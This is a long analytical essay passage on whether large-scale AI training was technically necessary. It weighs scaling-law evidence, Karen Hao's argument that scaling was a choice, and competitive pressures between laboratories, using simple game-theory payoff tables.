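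The 2020 scaling law also looks poor when judged by the compute it requires. Its exponent is 0.05, so the compute a laboratory needs rises as the twentieth power of the factor by which it reduces loss. Computer scientists usually regard a method that scales this way as brute force, and as a hint that a better one exists. By outside estimates, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about seventy times the compute of its predecessor. In most industries, needing seventy times the input for one visible improvement would count as bad scaling.

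Ben Garfinkel had made a related point about OpenAI's 2018 estimate that compute in the largest runs was doubling every few months. Brockman used the trend to argue that AGI might be near. Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* argued the opposite. People already knew how much AI had improved, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each unit of it had achieved less than they thought. Such fast growth would also run into physical and financial limits sooner. People interpret similar trends this way in other fields. The drug industry worries about "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards) because new drugs arrive no faster even though research spending has grown exponentially.

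Garfinkel's reasoning about returns still holds, and compute grew more slowly over the decade than OpenAI's trend implied. But he also expected that, barring major changes, progress would slow down fairly soon and leave people underwhelmed, and neither happened in the years after GPT-3.

Altman's reply to diminishing returns is that the economic value of each added unit of intelligence rises "super-exponentially", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Suppose ten times the resources adds one unit of intelligence. If each unit multiplies the value of the system by ten, value keeps pace with spending despite the diminishing returns. If each unit only triples the value, spending grows faster than value and the strategy eventually loses money. "Super-exponential" means that the multiplier itself keeps growing, and if it passes ten, value grows faster than spending.

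Altman gives no evidence for this claim, although the rest of his case for investment depends on it. Anthropic's revenue offers it some support. Amodei told Patel that revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. But some of that growth must have come from customers starting to use abilities the models already had.

It is also unclear that returns diminish on the measures people care about. The evaluation group METR tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that this horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, along with compute. Multiplying compute has therefore coincided with multiplying the time horizon, whereas Altman's formula would predict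 adding a fixed amount. Algorithms also improved over those years, so compute can't explain all of the growth. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) leaves open whether exponential growth in effective compute will bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or something in between.

None of this shows that scale was technically unnecessary, since a wasteful method can still be the only one that works. But it does make it more likely that someone will eventually find a better one.

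### Abilities that appeared only at scale

Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the fullest explanation of why learning to predict text should give a model other abilities. He measures a model's error in bits per character, which is loss on a base-2 scale. Blind guessing gives an error of 8 bits. The model soon learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then that "Jefferson" and "Washington" often appear together. By then the error is down to about 2 bits.

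The patterns a model has left to learn are rarer and harder. Always getting "he" and "she" right reduces loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering that someone who died ten sentences ago is still dead reduces it by far less. People predict text at close to 0.7 bits per character. Branwen claims that causes, motives and logic are all part of what a model must still learn to match them, so the last small reductions in loss are the ones that require intelligence.

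This also suggests why a small model might never learn to add. Memorising a few common sums is the easiest way to predict them. Once a model has seen enough different sums, memorising them all takes more room than a general procedure for addition, so training starts to favour the procedure. Branwen thinks something similar happened with learning from examples in the prompt, which GPT-3 could do and GPT-2 mostly couldn't.

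He overstates how much the loss fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He calculates that it halved, but he uses a base-2 figure for GPT-2 and a natural-logarithm figure for GPT-3. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, this helps his case, because a smaller improvement in prediction brought the new ability.

Branwen long doubted that good enough prediction must amount to intelligence. The idea struck him as something like a magic trick, since it might have needed more text than exists or models vastly larger than anyone could build. He admits that GPT-3 surprised him, and he knows of no one who had predicted, in numbers, the point at which this would happen.

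Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, agrees that particular abilities are hard to forecast and sometimes arrive abruptly. But he told Patel that the underlying process is often smooth. Before a model gets a sum right, the probability it gives to the right answer may already have climbed from one in a million to one in a thousand. So a researcher with a fine enough measure could have watched addition develop in models that always failed at it. But she would have had to know what to look for, because an improvement from one in a million to one in 100,000 looks like failure to anyone who doesn't expect it to continue.

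Some training methods also became useful only once models were large. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* quotes Amodei as saying that the whole reason for scaling the models up was that they "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. The same post reports evidence from open-source projects that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining. Davidson notes that many improvements to algorithms bring little benefit in small training runs, or even do harm.

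The most convincing part of the case is that somebody probably had to train a few models at what was then an enormous scale to find out what they could do. That doesn't mean a dozen laboratories each had to train their own, or that the runs had to keep growing at the same rate afterwards.

### Small models and their large ancestors

Branwen expected efficient models to come later, since it is "easier to make something efficient after it exists than before". Many small models have indeed learned from the outputs of large ones. But the fact that people built them this way doesn't show that it was the only way.

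Branwen himself asks why anyone needs to train large networks when small ones with the same performance provably exist. He guesses that a large network contains a vast number of smaller ones, and that one of them is likely to suit the problem. If so, a large training run is partly a search for a good small model, and a better search method might cost much less. But nobody had such a method in 2020, which is a problem for the critics' argument.

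DeepMind came closest to testing another route. In 2020, Branwen described it as holding a "weak" scaling hypothesis. In this view, compute matters, but researchers still have to find the right algorithms for each faculty of the mind and assemble them, with neuroscience as a guide. On the "strong" hypothesis, which he attributed to Sutskever and Amodei, one simple architecture would develop these faculties by itself as it grew. DeepMind had Google's money and a much larger staff than OpenAI, and Branwen expected it to continue at its own pace for another decade or two. But by December 2021 it had trained Gopher, a language model bigger than GPT-3.

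DeepMind, the best-funded supporter of an alternative to scaling, turned to large language models after a competitor succeeded with them. This is decent evidence that scaling worked better than DeepMind's approach, but weaker evidence that the approach would have failed, because DeepMind switched before finishing its own programme. Most of the money has gone to scaling since then, and the other approaches have never had a comparable trial.

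### The doubts of 2024 and 2025

Late in 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. OpenAI's was Orion, which it released the following February as GPT-4.5. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. In a talk that MacKenzie quotes, he also argued that "we've achieved peak data", because there is only one internet and the laboratories had used it.

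GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this. It cost fifteen times as much as GPT-4o per input token and ten times as much per output token, and many users saw little reason to pay. Glenn Lockwood's note *GPT 4.5* calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". GPT-5 came out that summer, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that it had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, a first for the GPT series.

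Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, had already warned against concluding that scaling had stopped working. Outsiders knew that laboratories had trained larger models without releasing them, but not why, and would struggle to tell an engineering failure from a fundamental limit on scaling. The three also noted that Sutskever's interests had changed, since at OpenAI he had needed to raise money for compute, and now he had to persuade investors that a company with much less of it could compete. The same caution applies to Altman and Amodei, whose companies raise money on the belief that scaling works.

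A shortage of chips explains a good deal of the pause. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts GPT-5's pretraining at about 10²⁷ FLOP if it had kept to the pattern of earlier GPTs. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated for the article that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would tie up at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. Meanwhile, its researchers had found a way to improve their models with less compute.

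### What followed

The cheaper way was to train models to reason. Laboratories took an existing base model, such as GPT-4o, and applied reinforcement learning on problems that a computer could grade, as AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes. The resulting models wrote out long reasoning before answering, which used more inference compute. Amodei told Patel that longer reinforcement learning on a wide variety of tasks gave Anthropic the same log-linear gains as pretraining had.

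According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The index combines many benchmarks to put models on a single scale, using the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The speedup began some months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so the two only loosely coincide.

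Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch also cautions that inference compute, reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all increased within the same few months, so its data can't separate their effects.

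The laboratories also sped up at different times. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations and that Anthropic adopted it later.

Pretraining also recovered. OpenAI measures its base models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists figures from Pachocki that put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain found that the decline in loss sped up sevenfold, from 0.022 a year to 0.156. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased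 Anthropic model from November 2026 has a sharply lower loss than its predecessors and a capability score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

The people who said scaling was over were wrong, at least about what would happen next. Genewein and colleagues mention that later models produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks.

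But the recovery doesn't show that bigger pretraining runs caused it. Most of the Claude models of 2026, even some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and reinforcement learning combined, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, although a reply there points out that Anthropic's very largest models may have used more. The old pattern would have required 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5 a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, credits better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports. AI systems may have helped to find those algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks they have already sped up Anthropic's research dramatically.

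Believers in technical necessity can still argue that finding better algorithms takes compute. Laboratories run many experiments before they commit to a recipe, as You told Transformer, and the FLOP count of the final run doesn't include those experiments. The AI agents that now help with research need chips too. This is a reasonable defence of owning a lot of compute, but OpenAI acted on a different claim in 2020, that the way to get a better model was to train a much bigger one.

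## Karen Hao's case that scaling was a choice

Karen Hao thinks OpenAI bet on bigger models as much because of its founders and finances as because of what anyone knew about neural networks. She grants that scaling worked remarkably well. But she argues that a few people chose it over other kinds of AI research, that the industry then followed them, and that the public could have had the benefits of AI without most of the harms.

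Hao began reporting on AI for *MIT Technology Review* in 2018 and spent three days inside OpenAI the next year. She told Culver (2026) in *Age of the tech empires* that she had pitched the visit as a chance for the company to reintroduce itself after its recent changes. Her profile described an organisation far more secretive and competitive than its public image, and OpenAI didn't speak to her for three years. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) reports that when she was working on her book, OpenAI's press office invited her to interview employees at its headquarters and then withdrew the invitation. She interviewed about 90 current and former OpenAI people anyway. According to Hendrix, she also interviewed 40 people from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the data-labelling company Scale AI.

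Hao's *Empire of AI* won the National Book Critics Circle award for nonfiction. Deck, reviewing it for *The Nation*, found her thesis compelling but thought she often left it in the background to return to intrigue at OpenAI's offices. Her interviews since publication are therefore a useful guide to the argument, because she has to state it in a few sentences. Shortly before the book came out, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had cooperated with only two books about the company, neither of them hers, and that some people were intent on twisting things. His complaint was about fairness and didn't address her argument about scale.

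### An unpopular bet

Hao says that in about 2017, AI researchers ranged from those who thought the field already had the techniques it needed and should scale them up to those who thought it had to find new ones. OpenAI put itself at the scaling end, where few others were. Hao told Culver that this gave OpenAI a bad reputation, because researchers didn't think it was innovative to take existing methods and throw "spaghetti at the wall". OpenAI had little to show for its approach for several years. After GPT-2 and Microsoft's $1 billion investment, people noticed that large language models were interesting and could attract serious money.

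Hao explains the bet mainly by OpenAI's position. Google had hired so much of the talent that a newcomer could hardly expect to beat it on ideas. Building bigger models also brought fairly steady gains, while breakthroughs are unpredictable. Altman's great strength was raising money, which scaling needs most. StationLM's *We All Suffer from OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale w/ Karen Hao* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, extends this explanation to OpenAI's charitable mission. The mission attracted researchers while OpenAI was short of capital, and OpenAI abandoned it once money became the bottleneck.

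Brodsky's *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'* relays Hao's view that belief also mattered. Hao describes Sutskever as an absolutist who thought a large enough network, fed enough data, would develop humanlike intelligence. In her account, Altman saw scaling as the fastest way to dominate, and Brockman was the engineer who could make it happen.

OpenAI's published emails support much of this. The founders worried constantly about Google, and Brockman found that potential backers much preferred investing to donating. But the emails don't show that OpenAI thought it had all the techniques it needed. In July 2017 Sutskever listed several ideas that AI still lacked, and he wanted more compute partly because he expected it to help researchers find them. That puts him closer to the middle of Hao's spectrum than she does. Her description fits OpenAI better in 2020, when it scaled up GPT-2's design a hundredfold,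 than in 2017.

Altman's talent for fundraising also explains how OpenAI paid for scaling better than why it wanted to scale. When Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs in June 2017, Altman was still running the start-up investor Y Combinator and Musk was OpenAI's main donor.

The emails still support Hao's most important point, that scaling was a choice. Sutskever based his confidence on five years of good results and a rule of thumb about how long researchers can wait for an experiment to finish. Equally well-informed people could have looked at the same record and spent the money differently, as several at DeepMind did.

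### Speed before efficiency

OpenAI's leaders described the search for AGI as a winner-take-all race. Hao thinks this determined both whether and how they would scale. A laboratory that expects second place to be worthless buys chips now instead of spending a year looking for a method that needs a tenth of the compute, as it could if it expected to share the field. She cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced a competitive model with fewer chips, as a sign that the more efficient approach had been available all along.

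Laboratories handle their data with the same haste. Until about 2020, researchers commonly published their training datasets so that others could repeat the work. Brodsky describes how that practice faded, partly for commercial reasons and partly because nobody could document hundreds of billions of tokens scraped from the web. Larger models also kept showing abilities that nobody had trained them for, which encouraged developers to stop choosing data carefully and collect everything they could.

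Scaling has undermined a basic precaution in machine learning. Researchers keep test data out of training because a model can otherwise score well by remembering the answers. Hao says, "We cannot even guarantee a test-train split anymore." OpenAI had this problem with GPT-3, but it found the error too late and judged retraining too expensive. GPT-3 therefore gives Hao a clear example of the size of a run making the science worse.

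Hao also calls the field "more alchemical than scientific", since researchers add compute and data and hope that something emerges. Researchers can often forecast a model's loss before they train it, so this description is unfair to the part of scaling that works best. It is more accurate about models' abilities, because the people who trained GPT-3 did not know in advance which ones it would have.

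### Money and the losing side

Hao relies on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who have written a history of technological change, to argue that AI could have developed differently. As she summarised their view for Culver, a technology gets built when an ambition that people rally around meets enough capital and political will. The rich and powerful have most of the capital, so the technologies that get built are mostly the ones they imagined. Other ideas may be just as good, but they go untested because nobody funds them.

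Hao's main example is older than OpenAI. Early AI researchers were split between symbolists, who thought intelligence came from knowledge and tried to write that knowledge into machines, and connectionists, who thought it came from learning and built neural networks that learned from data. The symbolists were ahead for a long time. In 2012 a deep neural network, AlexNet, won the leading image-recognition contest, and Google bought its creators' company. Deep learning improved Google's search advertising, the profits paid for more deep learning, and graduate students stopped studying symbolism, which in Hao's words "just died on the vine".

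Hao's account relies on path dependence, in which early events make one option more and more attractive whether or not it was the best. It is persuasive for the years after 2012 but less so for 2012 itself, because AlexNet needed only two graphics cards and won the ImageNet competition before Google's money arrived. The money widened a lead that the connectionists had already gained by getting better results.

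The example also complicates the rest of her argument. If commercial money was already drawing researchers towards whatever big companies could sell, then OpenAI's founders had less influence than she gives them, and another company might have done much the same thing. Yet she told The Intercept (2026) that the public thinks of AI as huge, resource-hungry language models "because OpenAI made certain choices". Both could be partly true. Capital may have made some sort of scaling likely, while OpenAI decided when it happened and that it would happen with text. Attributing more of the outcome to capital, however, leaves less of it to Altman's and Sutskever's choices.

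### The parallels with empire

Hao first planned a book about AI and colonialism, and later decided that OpenAI's history was the best way to tell that story. She draws four parallels between AI companies and the old empires. The parallels are a moral charge, and critics and admirers tend to treat them that way, but each also bears on whether scaling was a choice.

Hao compares AI companies to empires, which seize resources and then rewrite the rules to suggest that the resources had always been theirs. She says the companies train on writers' and artists' work without credit or payment, and on photographs that people posted to Flickr years ago with no idea where they might end up. If she is right, scaling looked cheaper than it was, and a developer who had to pay for every page would have had a strong reason to pick fewer and better ones. This argument has limits, because the laboratories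 did pay for their chips and kept buying more as their total costs rose.

Her second parallel is exploited labour, which she also traces to scale. Culver raised the workers in poorer countries who sift through the worst material on the internet for very low pay. When people tell Hao, as they often do, that social media needs such workers too, she answers that AI would not need all of them if companies built it differently. By her account, a company that scrapes the whole English-language web collects a great deal of vile material. The dataset is too large for anyone to clean properly, so the company also filters what the finished model writes. To train that filter, people have to read and label examples of everything it should block.

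The explanation is sound but incomplete, since size is only one of the causes. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao says OpenAI hired Kenyan workers to help build its filter because it was about to give millions of people a model that could write anything. A smaller chatbot trained on carefully chosen text would presumably need less filtering, but it would still need some because its users would try to make it write abuse.

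The control of knowledge is the parallel that matters most to whether scaling was necessary. Most AI researchers now work for the companies or take money from them, so the companies largely decide what the field investigates. Defenders of scaling point out that no other approach has matched it, but Hao can reply that the other approaches lost their students and funding before anyone could tell whether they would. That is a serious reply, and it means the defenders can't treat the lack of competitors as proof that scaling was necessary. But if the companies have distorted the evidence, nobody knows how the alternatives would have done, so the reply doesn't establish Hao's much stronger claim that today's scale is "totally technically unnecessary".

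She also told The Intercept that companies censor research that reveals inconvenient truths. Some may, but they don't do so consistently. In 2022, DeepMind published a very inconvenient finding for the field, that laboratories, including DeepMind, had been making their models too large for their data.

Finally, Hao argues that empires justify themselves by pointing to a worse one. She says OpenAI's people used to cast Google as the evil empire, and Silicon Valley now casts China in that role. Readers therefore have reason to be suspicious whenever a company says that competition forces it to grow, since the company is usually asking for something at the time. But the fear may still be sincere, since Musk and Microsoft's Kevin Scott both expressed their fear of Google in private, with only their own colleagues to persuade.

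Hao's comparison with colonialism reflects her view that greed alone cannot explain the AI companies. She told Scientific American that colonialism is "the fusion of capitalism and ideology". She thinks some people at these companies believe in AGI almost religiously while others find the belief useful, and after years of reporting she cannot say which is true of Altman. She calls AGI an article of faith because scientists don't agree on what intelligence is and about 75% of the researchers in a 2025 survey did not think the field was on a path to AGI.

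That survey measured what researchers expected in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. A laboratory can also find out whether a larger model writes better code without defining intelligence. Hao has also been too pessimistic about demand. She told Culver that the AI bubble was about to implode, partly because people were not willing to pay for AI at the rate companies need. But Anthropic's revenue had grown at least ninefold in 2025, so customers were clearly willing to pay, although the company's spending may yet exceed its income.

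### Bicycles and rockets

Hao's alternative starts from a comparison she often makes between the word "AI" and the word "transportation", which covers everything from a bicycle to a rocket. People campaign for particular kinds of transportation, such as buses or cycle lanes, rather than for transportation in general, and they argue about what each costs. In her view, the AI companies advertise the benefits of bicycles while they build rockets.

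In a keynote at an MIT symposium on gender, empire and AI in March 2026, Hao said that "this scale is unnecessary," according to MIT News' *What's the right path for AI?*. She wants small models instead, each built for one well-defined problem that suits a computer and trained only on carefully selected data about that problem. Her standard example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel-winning program for predicting protein shapes. She also recommended the work of Climate Change AI, whose projects include making buildings more energy-efficient, tracking emissions and forecasting extreme weather.

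Hao raised another advantage of such systems on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. When developers know exactly what a system is for, they can work out in advance how it might fail, which is very hard to do for a chatbot that people may ask about anything.

Hao cares about who builds AI systems as well as how large they are. Mahale uses Hao's statement that decolonial AI has to be local as the headline of *how the imperial myth of AI's inevitability fuels resource extraction*. Hao's book describes an Indigenous couple in New Zealand who built a language model to help new speakers learn te reo Māori.

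Brodsky's examples of this other path include Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser trained on recordings that volunteers donated, and BLOOM, a language model from an international group of researchers. BLOOM's researchers documented every source of data and invited outsiders to audit the collection. The model was an alternative to OpenAI's secrecy and indiscriminate scraping, but it has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. So a laboratory can treat its data with care and still build a very large model, and some of what Hao objects to is bad practice that happened to accompany scale.

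Hao's alternative depends on what counts as a benefit of AI. AlphaFold cannot find the bug in a program or explain a tenancy agreement. If those abilities count as benefits, Hao has to show that small systems could provide them, and her favourite examples don't. If she excludes them, she is judging which abilities are worth having. That judgement may be sound, but it would then be misleading to call the scale *technically* unnecessary.

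Hao has a decent answer to this. Altman said in 2019 that AI might eliminate poverty, solve climate change and cure a huge amount of disease. He didn't ask for billions of dollars to help people with everyday tasks such as understanding a tenancy agreement. If companies justify large general-purpose models by promising cures, it is fair to ask whether a specialised tool would find the cures sooner. A few celebrated successes can't settle that question, which requires a comparison across many problems, including the expense of building a separate system for each one.

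Her remark to The Intercept that the new data centres are "not technically necessary" has a similar problem. Companies use data centres to run models as well as to train them. When OpenAI had to turn people away from ChatGPT in early 2023, it had already trained the model. A more efficient model would have let it serve more of them with the chips it had, but a popular general-purpose assistant needs a lot of hardware to run, however its developers trained it.

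### The AI Resist List

In May 2026 Hao and a group of researchers and journalists launched *The AI Resist List*, an online database of resistance to the AI industry. They write on the site that AI's present course came from "thousands of subjective decisions of a tiny elite" and continues because people everywhere take part in it or silently consent. Molnar (2026), who helped build the list, writes in *The World Is Already Resisting AI* that its core claim is that "scale at all costs" is not inevitable.

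The entries range from lawsuits to art. In New Mexico, an environmental law group sued a county that had approved a huge data centre for OpenAI's Stargate project. A Japanese union petitioned to make IBM disclose the data behind an AI system that helps set wages, and won a favourable settlement. Residents of Quilicura, near Santiago in Chile, spent twelve hours answering 25,000 questions that people had typed into what looked like a chatbot. Hao said in Democracy Now!'s *AI Resist List* that protests had stalled more than $100 billion worth of data centres in 2025.

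The list extends Hao's argument from the past to the present. Even if OpenAI's founders had no real alternative in 2017, companies that want to keep scaling need land, power, planning permission and workers, which people can refuse to provide. Future scaling is therefore a political choice, and the stalled projects are good evidence of that. But they don't show what a town or country gives up by refusing, or whether the work a data centre would have done could be done without it.

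### What the choice leaves open

Hao shows convincingly that particular people chose to scale, at a time when most of their colleagues were doing something else and the evidence was thin. But scaling could have been a choice and still have been the only way to get its benefits. To conclude that it was unnecessary, she also has to show that some other line of research would have led to comparable benefits at lower cost. The book's reporting is mainly about the choice. For the alternatives, she relies on AlphaFold, DeepSeek and a handful of smaller projects, and on the argument that industry money kept other approaches from being tried.

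Hao's history also helps people who blame competition. She attributes the bet on scale in large part to Google's hold on talent, and the hurry to the fear of coming second. Musk tells nearly the same story. In July 2026 he said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI, and that OpenAI's founding and Anthropic's later split from it had sped up the race he hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He runs a competitor and had lost his lawsuit against OpenAI two months earlier, so he had reasons to say his good intentions had gone wrong, but emails from the time of OpenAI's founding also show that he feared Google.

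Hao would say that Musk and Altman turned AI development into a race. She told Culver that both wanted to be "the good guys" who saved humanity from Google, and that this vanity was part of the project from the start. In her view, they could have founded a laboratory that did different research and let Google do as it liked. Those who blame competition think such a laboratory would soon have become irrelevant. They can accept almost everything Hao reports about OpenAI and disagree with her only about what would have happened to a company that didn't compete.

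## The case that competition left labs no alternative

People who think competition forced labs to scale believe that restraint by one lab would have achieved nothing. In their view, if OpenAI had held back in 2018, Google or another company would have trained the large models anyway, and OpenAI would have lost its researchers, its backers and any influence over the technology.

Anthropic's leaders reason this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wanted a company that succeeded commercially while taking more care, so that competitors would copy its precautions. But such a company has more influence when it leads, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

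### The pressures on a single laboratory

The commercial record so far is evidence against the belief that the winner takes all. That belief gives a laboratory the strongest motive to hurry, since any delay might lose it everything. OpenAI had the best-known product in the field, yet Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as the company now winning. Even after losing the lead, OpenAI had annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) of $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026), from the daily news briefing Ghosts in the Machine.

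The belief is more plausible for research than for sales. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a laboratory a few months ahead can use them to extend its lead. Amodei thinks this feedback, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026. That makes the fear of coming second more reasonable now than in 2018, when no model could do such work.

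Compute also keeps competitors out. Any laboratory can copy a published method for free, but a chip rented by one company is unavailable to the others. Even OpenAI runs short of compute. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because its Astra model was using so much capacity. But high costs also keep the number of frontier companies small, which makes it easier for them to reach an agreement.

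Investors add to the pressure to scale because they pay for growth they can see. Hürriyet Daily News reports that by the time of the Musk trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and had yet to make a profit. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told the paper that investing in AI had stopped being speculative and now resembled building a car factory ahead of demand. Shareholders who fund that investment expect the demand to follow. On 4 December 2026, after a report that OpenAI's revenue had been flat since September and was almost a fifth below its own forecast, South Korea's main share index fell 5.2%. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 7.5% before the American market opened.

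Those investors were reacting to disappointing sales, and it is less clear that they would punish a company for training a smaller model. Anthropic provides a small test because, ten days after its shares began trading, it postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

Researchers tend to join labs with plenty of chips, since they can't test an idea on a frontier model without access to one. Each good researcher who joins a lab also makes it more attractive to others. Amodei believes the job market can reward caution too. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a plausible account of how safety measures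 spread, but Amodei is praising his own company, and he doesn't mention anyone who joined because it had bought fewer chips.

Long supply contracts make it harder to change course. Data centres take years to build, so a lab has to order computing power well before it knows how much it will need. In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, when its annualised revenue was about $20 billion. A company that must pay for its chips anyway saves little by leaving them idle. But the contracts don't oblige it to train bigger models, and it could use the same chips to serve customers.

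The rivalry between the United States and China is the hardest of these pressures to relieve, because no regulator has authority over both countries. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected such calls in October 2026, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. But Amodei notes that the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The rivalry doesn't explain how scaling began, since OpenAI's founders were worried mainly about Google. It also doesn't require a particular pace, because a country can give up part of a large lead and stay ahead. Amodei argues that American companies could slow down together without losing their lead.

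### Two laboratories and their payoffs

An example from game theory separates what one lab can do from what all labs can do. Suppose two labs, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves or to scale. Each pair of numbers gives the value of the result to A, then to B.

| | B restrains itself | B scales |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A scales** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

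If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by scaling. If B scales, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by scaling. Whatever B does, A does better by scaling, and the same is true for B. So both scale and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone doesn't solve it, because A would gain by scaling even if it were certain that B would hold back. A penalty can solve it, such as a government fine on any laboratory that scales. If the fine were worth 1.5, scaling alone would yield 2.5, less than the 3 from joint restraint. Scaling when the other laboratory does too would yield 0.5, less than the 1 from holding back alone. Both laboratories would then hold back, and both would be better off than without the fine.

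The payoff could instead be 4 for joint restraint and only 3 for scaling alone if a reckless race might end in a disaster that hurts the winner too.

| | B restrains itself | B scales |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A scales** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to hold back, A should hold back too, because 4 is better than 3. If A expects B to scale, A should scale, because 2 is better than 1. Both labs holding back and both labs scaling are therefore stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post.

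The example even says how much trust A needs. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will hold back:

payoff from restraint = 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

payoff from scaling = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint pays better when *p* is more than one half. This condition is harder to meet when there are more competitors. If A has four competitors that decide independently, and any one of them scaling is enough to spoil the arrangement, A must think each is at least 84% likely to hold back for restraint to pay better.

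In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory that says it can't safely stop on its own is right. In the stag hunt, it is right whenever it has good reason to distrust its competitors. But it doesn't follow in either game that the laboratories couldn't stop together.

Executives' public appeals for restraint can't show whether laboratories are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. 新智元 reports that Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November 2026 that OpenAI increasingly had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to the same standards. This sounds like a stag hunt, in which each laboratory would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for joint restraint, because it prefers that to a race, and would then break the agreement because it gains most when only the others hold back. Reliable inspection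 may be enough in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty for cheating, either by law or because the other laboratories would notice and stop cooperating.

### Scaling early to avoid a jump

OpenAI has also defended early scaling as the safer course. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was early AGI followed by slow progress. They expected starting early to leave less of a compute overhang and make coordination easier.

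Suppose the largest training run that laboratories can afford grows fourfold a year. If they use all the compute they can afford, they scale up fourfold each year and can study each model before building the next. If they wait three years and then use everything, they scale up 64-fold at once.

The argument assumes that the chips would have piled up even if the laboratories hadn't bought them, but the laboratories' orders help pay for the next factories and chip designs. If the largest affordable run would have grown only 1.5-fold a year without those orders, waiting three years would produce a 3.4-fold jump, which is smaller than a single step on the faster path. Altman weakened the case in 2024, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip production. Someone worried mainly about unused computing power would be unlikely to want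 so many more chips. He could reply that OpenAI would use the new chips immediately, but this would prevent an overhang only by making each step larger.

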